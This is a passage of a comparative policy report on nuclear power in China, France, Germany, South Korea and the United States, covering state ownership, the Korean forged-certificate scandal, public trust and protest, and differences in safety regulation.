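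China supports its nuclear companies in other ways that would work equally well for private owners. Nye describes sales-tax rebates that last up to 15 years and provide about 10% of a typical listed nuclear company's net profits. Reactor owners also pay a set share of their revenue into a central fund for spent fuel, starting five years after a plant opens. In return, they no longer face an unknown bill for waste decades later.

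### Long commitments and large losses

A government that owns the builder can order reactors years ahead. China's State Council approved 46 reactors between 2019 and 2024, and Nye reports that no project with the Council's approval has ever been cancelled. Managers at the state companies have to meet targets for new capacity, and equipment makers such as Shanghai Electric have invested in factories and staff because they expect the orders to continue.

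Bloomberg's *China Approves 10 New Reactors in Nuclear Power Ramp-Up* (2025) puts the price of each newly approved Chinese reactor at $2.7 billion and contrasts it with Hinkley Point C in Britain, where two reactors are expected to cost £47.9 billion ($63.7 billion). But state-owned companies also own Hinkley Point C. EDF is building it, with CGN as a minority partner.

State commitment also lasts only as long as the policy behind it. In 2017, after President Moon Jae-in took office promising to phase out nuclear power, KHNP's board suspended work on two reactors for about three months. In the United States, TVA finished only seven of the 17 reactors it planned. One of them, Watts Bar 1, took 23 years and cost $6.8 billion, more than 18 times its original price, according to MIT Technology Review's *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea’s nuclear industry* (2019).

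Flamanville 3 is the clearest case of a state-owned company running late and over budget despite its supposed advantages. When work began, the French state held more than 80% of EDF, which again acted as its own architect-engineer and had built more reactors than any other utility in Europe. The project still took 17 years and cost about four times EDF's first estimate, excluding interest during construction.

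In 2019 Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, reviewed the project at the government's request. He found that EDF had started with an unrealistic budget and an unfinished design, managed the work poorly, and suffered from a loss of skills across the French industry. The same year, the safety regulator required EDF to repair eight faulty welds in steam pipes that pass through the reactor building's double wall, which delayed the plant by about three more years.

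EDF could absorb these losses because the French state backed it. By contrast, SCANA, a private utility in South Carolina, abandoned two half-built reactors in 2017, although its minority partner was owned by the state government. France at least got a working reactor for its money. But a company that can count on a rescue has less reason to check its budget and design before it starts building.

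Chinese state companies have had cost overruns too. CGN built two reactors of the same type as Flamanville's at Taishan, with EDF as a minority partner, and Liu found that their cost rose from about 50 billion to 85 billion yuan.

### The forged certificates in South Korea

The Korean affair began with bribery and concealment inside KHNP. On 9 February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor lost all power for nearly twelve minutes, and the plant manager did not report it to the regulator until 12 March. He later said he had feared damaging public confidence and the plant's standing with KHNP's management. *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea’s nuclear mafia* (2020), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, quotes this account from the energy scholar Philip Andrews-Speed. In July 2012, The Korea Times (2012) reported that prosecutors suspected two KHNP vice-presidents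 and 16 of its engineers of taking money from subcontractors, some of which had supplied defective goods for years.

An outsider exposed the forgeries by tipping off KHNP about its parts suppliers on 21 September 2012, according to MIT Technology Review. On 5 November the economy ministry announced that eight suppliers had forged some 60 quality certificates, covering 7,682 parts delivered since 2003 (World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*). The parts, which included fuses, cooling fans and power switches, were worth about 820 million won (under $1 million) in total. Officials called them non-critical, but KHNP shut two reactors, Yonggwang 5 and 6, to replace them.

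A second tip, in April 2013, led investigators to a more dangerous fraud. It involved control cables, which carry signals from reactor systems such as cooling to the control room during an accident. Andrews-Speed traced how they got through:

1. In 2004 KHNP decided to buy this cable from a Korean company for the first time. It chose JS Cable, which could not yet make cable to the required specification.
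2. JS Cable hired a Korean firm, Saehan TEP, to test it. Saehan could not do the test for a loss-of-coolant accident, so it passed the work to a Canadian firm.
3. Only one of the first six samples passed. Two of the next six did, but nobody had first exposed those two to radiation, as the test required.
4. KHNP told KEPCO E&C to make the results acceptable. KEPCO E&C, Saehan and JS Cable then agreed to alter the reports so that every sample passed.

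KEPCO E&C should have stopped this. Its duties included inspecting suppliers' parts and vetting their test certificates, according to a New York Times report reposted by The Himalayan Voice (2013). Saehan's senior staff and investors included current and former KEPCO E&C employees or their relatives. Retired managers from KHNP and KEPCO E&C had also taken jobs with suppliers and testing firms, or invested in them.

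In late May 2013 the regulator ordered two reactors with the cables to shut down and barred two more from starting. That left 13 of the country's 23 reactors running (Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down reactors for falsified safety certifications*, 2013). The government expected demand of 79,000 megawatts that summer and generating capacity of 77,000 (World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*), and ordered a national energy-saving campaign.

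Later that year the government published the results of a wider search, reported in World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. Investigators had found 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents at 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 at eight further units, five of them still under construction. About 1% of the documents were forged in each group, but investigators had checked only about 1,100 documents per reactor in the first group, compared with 27,000 per unit in the second. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, the regulator's technical body, also listed 3,461 reports that were unclear or that it could not verify, more than the 2,176 it counted as false. The real number of forgeries was therefore probably higher.

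The government had charged 100 people by then, including a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice-president of KEPCO. *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down* (Ozharovsky, 2013) reported that the government had also dismissed the serving head of KHNP on 6 June. Courts eventually sentenced 68 people to a total of 253 years in prison. They included KHNP's former president, Kim Jong-shin, and a South Korean presidential aide whom Kim had bribed. An adviser to JS Cable received ten years.

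The public bore most of the financial loss. A parliamentary audit cited by the campaign group WISE (2017) put the cost of the shutdowns at 10 trillion won ($8.9 billion). KHNP sued the cable suppliers and others for about 400 billion won, but in 2020 the Supreme Court left it with 13.5 billion won because the supply contracts capped the companies' liability. The courts also rejected KHNP's claim that the cables had delayed two reactors under construction, because other parts were also defective (Baek, *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts*).

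As part of the reforms, KHNP, KEPCO E&C and two other state-financed nuclear companies promised to ban staff from owning suppliers' shares or working for suppliers after retirement. A 2014 amendment extended the nuclear safety law to the standards of parts, and other changes required every company in the supply chain to report problems. KHNP had not followed through on an earlier promise by the government, which had said it would bar suppliers that falsified documents from bidding for ten years. In February 2013, KHNP barred them for only six months.

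Andrews-Speed concluded that the reforms left in place the basic structure, in which KHNP built, owned and operated every plant and could influence KEPCO E&C. Collusion among suppliers also continued. In 2018 prosecutors charged six employees of two equipment makers, Hyosung and LS Industrial Systems, after a former Hyosung manager revealed that competitors had been deciding among themselves who would win KHNP's contracts. In January 2026 prosecutors indicted eight companies, including Hyosung, for rigging KEPCO equipment tenders worth about 670 billion won, though that case was not specifically about nuclear plants (Financial News' *Hyosung, HD Hyundai Electric and others to stand trial over KEPCO bid-rigging* (2026)).

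State ownership was only part of the cause. JS Cable and Saehan were not state companies, and Japan's mostly private nuclear utilities had a similar reputation for collusion with officials. A former SCANA executive agreed to plead guilty to fraud conspiracy over the abandoned reactors in South Carolina. The Korean forgeries were so easy because KHNP was the only customer and its sister company checked the paperwork, and a private monopoly could have been set up the same way.

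But government ownership made the problem harder to correct. Andrews-Speed partly blamed KHNP's weak management on the ministry's direct role in running the KEPCO group and on political appointments to its boards. The same government was promoting Korean reactors abroad, and the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety got 60% of its budget from KHNP. After outsiders told it what was happening, the government did shut reactors during a power shortage and prosecute its own executives.

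### Ownership and control

In his master's thesis, *The decline of civil nuclear power programs*, Lambert (2021) argues that state ownership best explains which countries' nuclear programmes advance. He lists its advantages as secure finance, a standard design, experience and fewer delays. By his calculation, reactors took an average of 5.2 years to build in South Korea, 5.4 in China (for its own designs), 6.3 in France and 6.6 in Canada, compared with 7.5 in Britain and 8 in the United States.

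The British figure is evidence against Lambert's hypothesis. State-owned utilities built Britain's commercial reactors, and the government began to privatise them only after the last one was finished. Japan, with mostly private utilities, had the shortest lead times of the six countries that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel compared. Lambert also formed his hypothesis by looking for what the successful programmes had in common, so testing it on those same countries would not be independent. And he counts France among the countries expanding rapidly, but in 2021 its only reactor under construction was Flamanville 3.

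Comparing each country with its own past is a better test, because ownership changed little while results changed a lot. A group of mostly private New England utilities built the Connecticut Yankee reactor in a little over three years, between 1964 and 1967. By the late 1970s, American utilities with the same kind of owners were taking twelve years or more to build a reactor. EDF, with the French state as its majority shareholder throughout, went from completing several reactors a year to spending 17 years on one.

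Some of the benefits credited to state ownership come from central control, where one body decides what to build and when. France had both state ownership and central control. China's central government owns most of CNNC, CGN and SPIC, but it could not get CNNC and CGN to settle on one version of the Hualong reactor, and SPIC took charge of the AP1000 family. In 2014 the government had the companies form an alliance to curb "detrimental or unseemly competition" in export markets.

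Germany's nuclear programme was centrally controlled but not centrally owned. Separate utilities all bought the Konvoi design from one manufacturer, and the federal parliament later set the closing dates for every plant by law. Neckarwestheim II, which belonged to the publicly owned EnBW, shut on the same day as the plants run by E.ON and RWE.

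## How did public trust shape each programme?

Distrust of nuclear power changed policy mainly where opponents found a party, a state government or a local authority willing to act on it. In 1978, opponents outnumbered supporters slightly in France and by more in West Germany. France completed its programme anyway, while Germany eventually closed every reactor. Two South Korean governments sceptical of nuclear power consulted the public about building reactors, and both went ahead when most people said yes. In China, street protests stopped two nuclear fuel projects within days, but the country kept building reactors on the coast.

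### Three kinds of trust

People may trust the technology, the operator and the regulator to different degrees. Those who trust the technology believe a well-run reactor is safe enough. Those who trust the operator expect it to be competent and honest, and those who trust the regulator expect it to find faults and act on them. The forged certificates in South Korea, for example, gave people reason to doubt KHNP and its suppliers, even if they thought the reactor design was sound.

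After the accident at Three Mile Island, many neighbours opposed restarting the undamaged reactor beside the one that had melted. In a non-binding vote in 1982, three nearby counties rejected a restart by about two to one. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the psychological harm of a restart. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it did not, and the reactor restarted in 1985.

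Polls rarely separate the three kinds of trust. Most pollsters ask whether people favour nuclear power, so the answers also reflect views on electricity prices, energy imports and climate change. The best early comparison comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, in which respondents said whether they found nuclear power worthwhile or its risks unacceptable. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), Koopmans and Duyvendak compared the answers with what each country built. In the table, a positive figure means more people found the risks unacceptable than found nuclear power worthwhile.

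| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 (points) | Opponents' lead, 1987 (points) | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50% | 66% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 5% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 44% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |
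| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |

(The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

Public opinion in 1978 was a poor predictor of how national nuclear programmes would develop. Belgians were about as hostile to nuclear power as West Germans, yet Belgium exceeded its plan. Italians were much more favourable, but Italy ended up with no nuclear power. Koopmans and Duyvendak concluded that opinion had followed policy, as people came to accept reactors where they saw no chance of stopping them and turned against them where opponents were winning.

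Two surveys are weak evidence for that claim, especially since the Chernobyl accident happened between them, in 1986. The 1974 plans are also a doubtful baseline, because several governments, including those of Belgium and France, later enlarged their programmes. But the table is evidence against the simpler idea that governments built reactors where the public wanted them.

More recent polls use different questions, so they show trends within countries better than differences between them. In the United States, Gallup found that support for nuclear energy rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025, although no large reactor is under construction there. In Germany, 59% of respondents to the ARD-DeutschlandTrend poll of April 2023 thought it was wrong to close the country's last nuclear plants that month. China has little independent polling on the subject.

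### Political openings and national stories

The best-known explanation of why protest had such different results is Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt asked how easily outsiders could influence a decision, and how well the state could carry it out afterwards. The answers place each country in one of four groups:

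| | State strong at carrying out policy | State weak at carrying out policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to outsiders** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to outsiders** | France | West Germany |

*Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) summarises the argument that the openness of a country's institutions determines which tactics opponents use, and the state's capacity determines how much their protest achieves. Opponents lobby, petition and stand for election where institutions are open, and turn to confrontation where they are closed. French and German opponents both occupied sites and fought the police, but only the German government struggled to get its plants built.

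Kitschelt also considered the rival explanation that governments protect nuclear power when they have no strong domestic oil companies to rely on. This fits France and the United States, but not West Germany and Sweden, which both retreated from nuclear power despite having weak energy industries.

The categories are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, calls Germany "quite open" because its federal system and strong courts give outsiders many points of access. A theory is hard to refute if researchers can classify the same country in opposite ways. But Kriesi agrees with Kitschelt on the more important point that opponents of a weak state can often block a project, even if they cannot get the policy they want. Rucht's *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), which compares three of the same countries, finds the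 concept too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics.

Other scholars start from what nuclear power meant to a nation. Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* (2009) introduces the "sociotechnical imaginary", roughly a shared picture of the future a technology should bring that a state builds into its laws and projects. American governments presented themselves as responsible regulators who had to contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean governments presented nuclear power as "atoms for development", a means of building the nation.

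Liability law illustrates the contrast. By the 2000s, the American system made about $10 billion available to compensate victims of an accident, while South Korea capped an operator's liability at 50 billion won, or roughly $40 million. According to Jasanoff and Kim, each country's picture of nuclear power helps explain why the two responded so differently to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the anti-nuclear movement. But South Korea was under authoritarian rule until 1987, so for much of the period a lack of opportunities for political action would also explain the difference.

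Gabrielle Hecht's *The Radiance of France* (1998) describes how French engineers and officials tied reactors to the recovery of national greatness after the Second World War. Koopmans and Duyvendak doubt that national pride can explain the outcome. In the 1970s the French anti-nuclear movement was the largest in Europe, and its protesters helped teach the Germans across the border, yet it collapsed within a decade. A stable national culture can't account for that collapse. Their objection applies less to Hecht's history, which mainly covers the years before mass protest began and explains why the French elite was so united. That unity mattered later, when opponents found few allies in the main parties.

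### One accident, two reactions

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was close to a natural experiment because its fallout reached several countries in the same days. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the protests reported by one national newspaper in each of four countries. Protest surged in West Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland and barely changed in France or the Netherlands. West Germany received more fallout on average than France, but contamination varied so much locally that some French regions recorded up to 400 times normal radiation.

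Officials reacted differently too. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, they forbade children to play on the grass. Across the river, around Strasbourg, the French authorities declared lettuces harmless, though they were very similar to those on the German side. The French government maintained that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and hardly anyone with power contradicted it. The West German government also said there was no acute danger, but state and local authorities ignored it and closed playgrounds and swimming pools.

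German opponents were already well organised. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a spent-fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The Social Democratic Party (SPD), then in opposition, had come out against the plant in 1984, and in autumn 1986 it called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. In France, all the major parties continued to support nuclear power. Voters who distrusted the official reassurances therefore had a large anti-nuclear party to support in Germany but not in France.

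### How Germany left nuclear power

The German movement's breakthrough came at Wyhl, a village in a wine-growing area near the French border. In February 1975 local people, students and French supporters occupied the site of a planned reactor. Police cleared them, but thousands returned within days and held the site for months. The utility never built the plant. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how opponents elsewhere copied the occupation and used the courts and the states' licensing powers to delay construction.

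Protest also produced a new party, the Greens, which entered the federal parliament in 1983 and joined a federal government for the first time in 1998, as junior partner to the SPD. In 2000 that government reached an agreement with the utilities, and in 2002 it made the agreement law. The law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. The utilities accepted this gradual exit in return for being able to run their plants undisturbed until they reached those limits.

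In 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats kept the ban on new plants but extended the lives of existing ones by an average of 12 years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Merkel suspended the extension, and the next day the federal and state governments agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors for three months. On 27 March the Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed for 58 years, and the Greens went on to lead a state government for the first time.

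Merkel asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, made up of technical experts, found that German plants had better protection against flooding and power loss than Fukushima had. The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply had 17 members, including scientists, clergy, politicians and a chemical company's chief executive. Some members thought a nuclear catastrophe so grave that nobody should weigh it against other risks, while others were willing to compare it with the risks of coal or renewables. Members on both sides supported leaving nuclear power within a decade because they believed Germany could replace it with less dangerous sources.

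In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. Merkel had changed direction before the Ethics Commission existed, so its report did more to justify the exit than to cause it. Fukushima made an unpopular policy much more politically damaging for the governing parties at a time when the SPD and Greens already had an alternative ready, though it revealed no new defect in German reactors.

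The Bertelsmann Foundation notes that Germany's last nuclear plants closed in April 2023, just as public distrust was beginning to weaken. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the Free Democrats had wanted to keep the plants running longer, but their coalition partners, the Greens, resisted. Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD settled the dispute by extending the reactors' operation by three and a half months.

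Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2025, called Germany's nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. But he governs with the SPD, their coalition agreement does not include a return to nuclear fission, and the former operators are dismantling the plants. The opponents of the 1980s needed years to turn hostile opinion into law, and supporters of nuclear power now face the same difficulty turning favourable opinion into law.

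### France's few openings

The French government launched its large reactor programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament. Local people could object at public inquiries, but these could not stop a project the state wanted. In 1977 a protester died when police used grenades against a large demonstration at the Superphénix reactor site in Creys-Malville, and construction continued.

Opponents had one clear success, at Plogoff in Brittany, where residents fought a planned plant for years. François Mitterrand cancelled it after winning the presidency in 1981. The Socialist government allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, but Kitschelt points out that regional bodies could overrule them, and that the government and EDF threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship. The government trimmed the national programme only slightly, and did so because it expected excess generating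 capacity. With the Socialists in power and still building reactors, the anti-nuclear movement had no major party left to turn to, and it shrank rapidly.

Before France's 2012 elections, the Socialists agreed with the Greens to cut the nuclear share of electricity from about three quarters to half by 2025, and a 2015 law adopted the target. Only the two reactors at Fessenheim closed as a result, in 2020. Public support for nuclear power had weakened after Fukushima but strengthened as energy prices rose in 2022. That February, President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for six new reactors, and in 2023 parliament dropped the 50% target. The swings in opinion made each policy change easier, but the operating fleet changed very little.

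### Three Mile Island and Shoreham

American opponents of nuclear power had more opportunities to intervene, and the Three Mile Island accident led to another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required workable emergency plans for the area around each plant, which normally required state and local governments to take part.

The Long Island Lighting Company had nearly finished its Shoreham reactor, east of New York City, when Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate residents safely. The county refused to take part in emergency planning, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported it. The plant's cost rose from an early estimate of about $70 million to almost $6 billion. In 1989 the company agreed to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar in return for higher electricity rates. Customers paid most of the cost of a reactor that had run only in low-power tests.

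Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, a plant just over the border in New Hampshire, and failed. In 1987 the commission changed its rules so that it could approve a utility's own emergency plan when local governments refused to cooperate, and Seabrook began commercial operation in 1990. The commission licensed Shoreham as well, but by then the plant's owner had agreed to close it. New York State could offer that owner a deal because it controlled the company's electricity rates, whereas Massachusetts had no control over the rates of Seabrook's main owner.

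Distrust explains only some of the American cancellations. Many came before Three Mile Island, when electricity demand was growing more slowly and plants were getting more expensive. Local opposition was most effective against projects already in financial trouble, which could least afford a delay.

### South Korea asks the public

South Korea began its programme under military rule, when open opposition was dangerous. After the country became a democracy in 1987, residents opposed nuclear waste sites more successfully than reactors. Large protests defeated proposals for Anmyeon Island in 1990 and Buan in 2003. The government then let towns compete for the site through local referendums instead of imposing it on them. It offered the host region about $300 million, annual fees and KHNP's headquarters. Gyeongju won in 2005, with almost 90% of its voters in favour.

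In 2017 President Moon Jae-in, despite his promised phase-out, let a citizens' panel decide whether to finish the two reactors on which KHNP had suspended work. These reactors, then called Shin Kori 5 and 6, were a little over a quarter complete. The process had three stages:

1. Pollsters surveyed about 20,000 people. Some 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop, and the rest were undecided.
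2. The organisers chose 500 people to reflect the population and its range of opinion, and gave them material from both sides.
3. In October, 471 of them met for three days, questioned experts and voted. The result was 59.5% for finishing the reactors and 40.5% for stopping.

Moon accepted the verdict. But 53% of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, compared with 10% who wanted it to rely more. Participants could think that abandoning half-built reactors was wasteful without wanting a larger fleet. Moon used the panel's preference for less nuclear power to support his phase-out. He also decided which questions went to the public, and cancelled plans for six other reactors without putting them to a similar panel.

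A similar consultation preceded the January 2026 decision. The previous government had planned two more large reactors, and President Lee Jae-myung, elected in 2025, had questioned whether new plants could be ready in time to meet growing demand. His climate and energy ministry held two public discussions and commissioned polls from two firms. The table gives the results from Financial News' *Over 60% of the public supports nuclear power plants* (2026).

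| Polling firm | Building "must definitely go ahead" | "Should preferably go ahead" | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup Korea | 32.5% | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| Realmeter | 43.1% | 18.8% | 61.9% |

The firms' findings differed on how strongly people felt, but both found a clear majority. More than 80% of respondents also considered nuclear power necessary, although they ranked renewable energy ahead of it as a source to expand, according to World Nuclear News' *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea* (2026). Later that month the minister, Kim Sung-hwan, confirmed that both reactors would go ahead.

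The polls probably made it easier for Lee's government to change its position, but they were not the only reason. Kim argued that South Korea needed nuclear power to replace coal and gas, and the reactors were already in an approved national plan. The published results are also weak evidence of trust in KHNP or the regulator, since people may want reactors because they see no better source of electricity. KHNP still has to find communities willing to host the new reactors.

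### Local protest in China

Kitschelt's theory concerns democracies, but China looks like an extreme version of the closed, strong state it describes. Yet Chinese protesters won two of the quickest victories against nuclear projects anywhere. In July 2013, the city of Jiangmen in Guangdong gave the public ten days to comment on a planned uranium-processing and fuel plant worth about 37 billion yuan ($6 billion). Hundreds marched against the plant, and the local authorities cancelled the project the next day. In August 2016, thousands protested in Lianyungang, in Jiangsu, over reports that the city might host a plant to reprocess spent fuel, a joint project of CNNC and the French company Areva. The city suspended its preparations within a week.

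Local leaders had good reason to give way, because their superiors judged them partly on keeping order and the state companies could look for another site. Neither project was a power reactor, and the protests did not challenge the national programme. Construction continued at the Tianwan nuclear plant, in the same municipality as the reprocessing site.

After Fukushima, China's central government restricted new nuclear construction to the coast until 2015, and the plants planned for inland provinces stayed on hold for years after that. Officials worried about cooling water and about contamination of the Yangtze, on which many millions of people depend. Wangjiang county in Anhui also petitioned against the Pengze plant, which Jiangxi province wanted to build across the river, and accused the plant's planners of understating the nearby population. Without independent polls or published deliberations,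 it is impossible to separate the effect of public fear from that of officials' own safety concerns.

### Distrust or divided parties?

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb tested the competing explanations on 18 industrialised democracies, including France, West Germany and the United States but not South Korea. For each country, Kolb counted the reactors that the industry had intended to run and calculated the share cancelled or closed before Chernobyl, excluding closures for purely technical or economic reasons.

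Disagreement among and within the political parties had the closest link to this score, followed by hostile public opinion. The strength of the protest movement made no significant difference. Open institutions, which are central to Kitschelt's theory, had no significant effect across all 18 countries, but they had one once Kolb removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had never started a nuclear programme. A government can drop the idea cheaply before the country has reactors. Once it has spent heavily on them, opponents usually have to obstruct plants one at a time, which open institutions help them do.

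A later comparison, Thurner and colleagues' *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* (2017), likewise argues that neither critical opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy. But Kolb's results cannot establish whether public hostility or party division came first, because the two tended to occur in the same countries. Politicians both influence and follow voters, as they did in West Germany. Protest created the Greens, competition from the Greens gave the SPD a reason to turn against nuclear power, and the SPD's change made opposition respectable.

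Public distrust therefore influenced policy most in Germany, where it helped to reshape the party system. Even there, the first phase-out law came 27 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

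## Why did the safety regulators work so differently?

The five regulators differed because they answered to different governments, courts and companies. American officials reviewed each utility's plant separately and let outsiders contest the licence in formal hearings. German states issued licences under federal instructions, so an election could change what a plant's owner had to do. French officials settled most safety questions in technical talks with EDF. After 1979, new requirements imposed during construction delayed American plants and raised their costs, but costs had already been rising steeply for about a decade. As of late 2026, the United States is rewriting most of its nuclear rules at once, and China's regulator needs many more staff to keep up with the country's reactors.

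### One application, five routes

The table shows how each country's system would handle a company's application to build a large reactor of a familiar type. The German row describes the rules before 2002, when parliament banned new reactors.

| Country | Who decides | Who reviews the design | Legal test | How outsiders can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | NRC staff, plus a committee of independent experts | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | Formal hearing before NRC judges, then federal courts |
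| Germany | State ministry, under federal instructions | Expert inspection bodies working for the state | Precautions that the state of science and technology requires | Written objections and a public hearing, then administrative courts |
| France | Government, on the regulator's advice; the regulator approves start-up | The regulator's experts and standing advisory groups | Measures that sufficiently prevent or limit the risks | Public inquiry, then the highest administrative court |
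| South Korea | Nuclear Safety and Security Commission | Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety | The commission's technical standards | Local hearings on environmental effects, then courts |
| China | National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), once the State Council has approved the project | NNSA's technical centre | Nuclear Safety Law of 2017 and NNSA regulations | Comments on environmental reports |

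All five regulators can also order changes after construction has begun. Late changes are expensive for the builder, because moving a pipe already set in concrete costs far more than moving one on a drawing. The NRC must normally show that a change brings a substantial safety gain worth its cost, but it adopted that test only in the 1980s, when most American plants were finished or well advanced. German authorities could add conditions to a licence as knowledge improved, but sometimes had to compensate the owner. After the Fukushima accident, Chinese inspectors checked every plant under construction and ordered better flood protection and backup power.

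### Changing requirements in the United States

Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Critics argued that it neglected safety to help the industry, and Congress split it up. The NRC took over safety in January 1975, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Utilities needed a construction permit, which was based on a preliminary design, and then an operating licence, which they applied for when the plant was nearly finished. Engineers were often still designing parts of the plant while crews poured concrete. If the NRC tightened its requirements in the meantime, the utility had to comply before it could start the reactor. Because nearly every plant was different, NRC staff also had to work out what each new requirement meant for each one.

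The Three Mile Island accident exposed a serious gap in the requirements, which concentrated on a set list of accidents that each plant had to withstand. This accident grew out of minor equipment failures that the operators misread. A government study published in 1975 had estimated the probability of many different chains of failure. Guerra and Khlaaf, safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, note that the study had rated this type of accident among the most probable. The NRC had distanced itself from the study shortly before the accident because of weaknesses in the data. After the accident, the NRC issued no full-power operating licences for more than a year. It ordered changes to control rooms, instruments, training and emergency plans at both running and unfinished plants.

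In 1989 the NRC introduced the combined licence, which lets a company build and run a plant with one approval. The company can use a design that the commission has already certified, and outsiders must raise most of their objections before construction starts. Vogtle 3 and 4 received the first combined licences in 2012.

The new system protected builders from late objections but required them to follow the approved design closely. In 2012 inspectors found that steel reinforcement for Vogtle 3's foundation differed from that design, and the owners needed a licence amendment before they could pour the concrete. The NRC now accepts that some of the changes it had to approve at Vogtle may not have been important to safety, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

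### Did changing rules raise American costs?

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that construction took 54% longer after Three Mile Island, and that each extra 1% of construction time raised costs by 1.9%. Together, these estimates imply that costs rose by a factor of about 2.3 (1.54 to the power of 1.9), not far below Pielke's figure of 2.8 for the median reactor then under construction. This is only a rough check, because it treats a delay caused by new safety rules like any other delay. High interest rates and weak demand also gave utilities reasons to slow down.

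Costs were already rising before the Three Mile Island accident. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus looked at 48 American reactors that utilities began building between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Over that period, overnight costs rose from $600–$900 per kilowatt to $1,800–$2,500, in 2010 dollars.

The accident can't explain that increase, but regulation might, since the number of rules grew quickly throughout the 1970s. In 1971 a federal court also ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine each plant's environmental effects properly. The commission took about 18 months to change its procedures, which delayed licences across the country.

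Other evidence suggests that regulation explains only part of the increase. A team led by the engineer Philip Eash-Gates reported in 2020 that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision went into redoing work to meet new rules, so regulation contributed to these indirect costs. But St. Lucie 2 was built quickly under the same regulator as much slower plants, which suggests that management mattered too.

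France also required changes after Three Mile Island, but its costs rose far less. EDF could design a change once and apply it to a series of similar reactors, while American utilities had to fit the new requirements into dozens of different plants, many of them half-built. The timing of the new rules and the number of designs they affected therefore mattered more than how many rules there were.

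### Courts and state governments in Germany

German law left the required level of safety open. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, a licence required the precautions necessary "in the light of the state-of-the-art of science and technology". Parliament chose this wording so that protection would improve as knowledge did, according to *Constitution and Laws*, a legal summary by the environment ministry (BMUV). Officials then decided which risks were acceptable, either in general regulations or plant by plant.

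The Federal Constitutional Court upheld this approach in 1978 in the first Kalkar case, which concerned a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. A lower court had asked whether a law worded so broadly was a sufficient basis for licensing such a risky technology, and the constitutional judges ruled that it was. Officials could grant a licence only if the latest science and technology made serious harm practically impossible. All citizens had to bear any uncertainty beyond that.

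The ruling let regulators respond to new research without waiting for parliament, but a company starting an eight-year project could not know exactly what it would have to build. In the extreme case of Kalkar, the builders finished the reactor in the mid-1980s, but the state's Social Democratic government withheld the final permits. In 1990 the constitutional court confirmed that a state must follow federal instructions on nuclear licensing even if it disagrees. The project ended the next year, and the reactor never ran.

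A later dispute over the Biblis A reactor in Hesse shows how politicians could reach opposite decisions under the same law. After an incident in 1987 and a safety assessment, the state ordered the reactor's owner, RWE, to make 49 safety improvements in 1991, and approved the first eight that year. *The Kernkraftwerk Biblis-A Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (Gille, 2002) traces what happened next. Coalitions of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats (CDU/FDP) favoured nuclear power, and coalitions of Social Democrats and Greens (SPD/Greens) opposed it.

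| Period | Government of Hesse | Federal government | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1991 | CDU/FDP | CDU/FDP | Hesse sought the safety improvements |
| 1991–1998 | SPD/Greens | CDU/FDP | Hesse refused further approvals and tried to close the plant; the federal ministry stopped it |
| 1998–April 1999 | SPD/Greens | SPD/Greens | The federal ministry withdrew its orders to keep the plant open |
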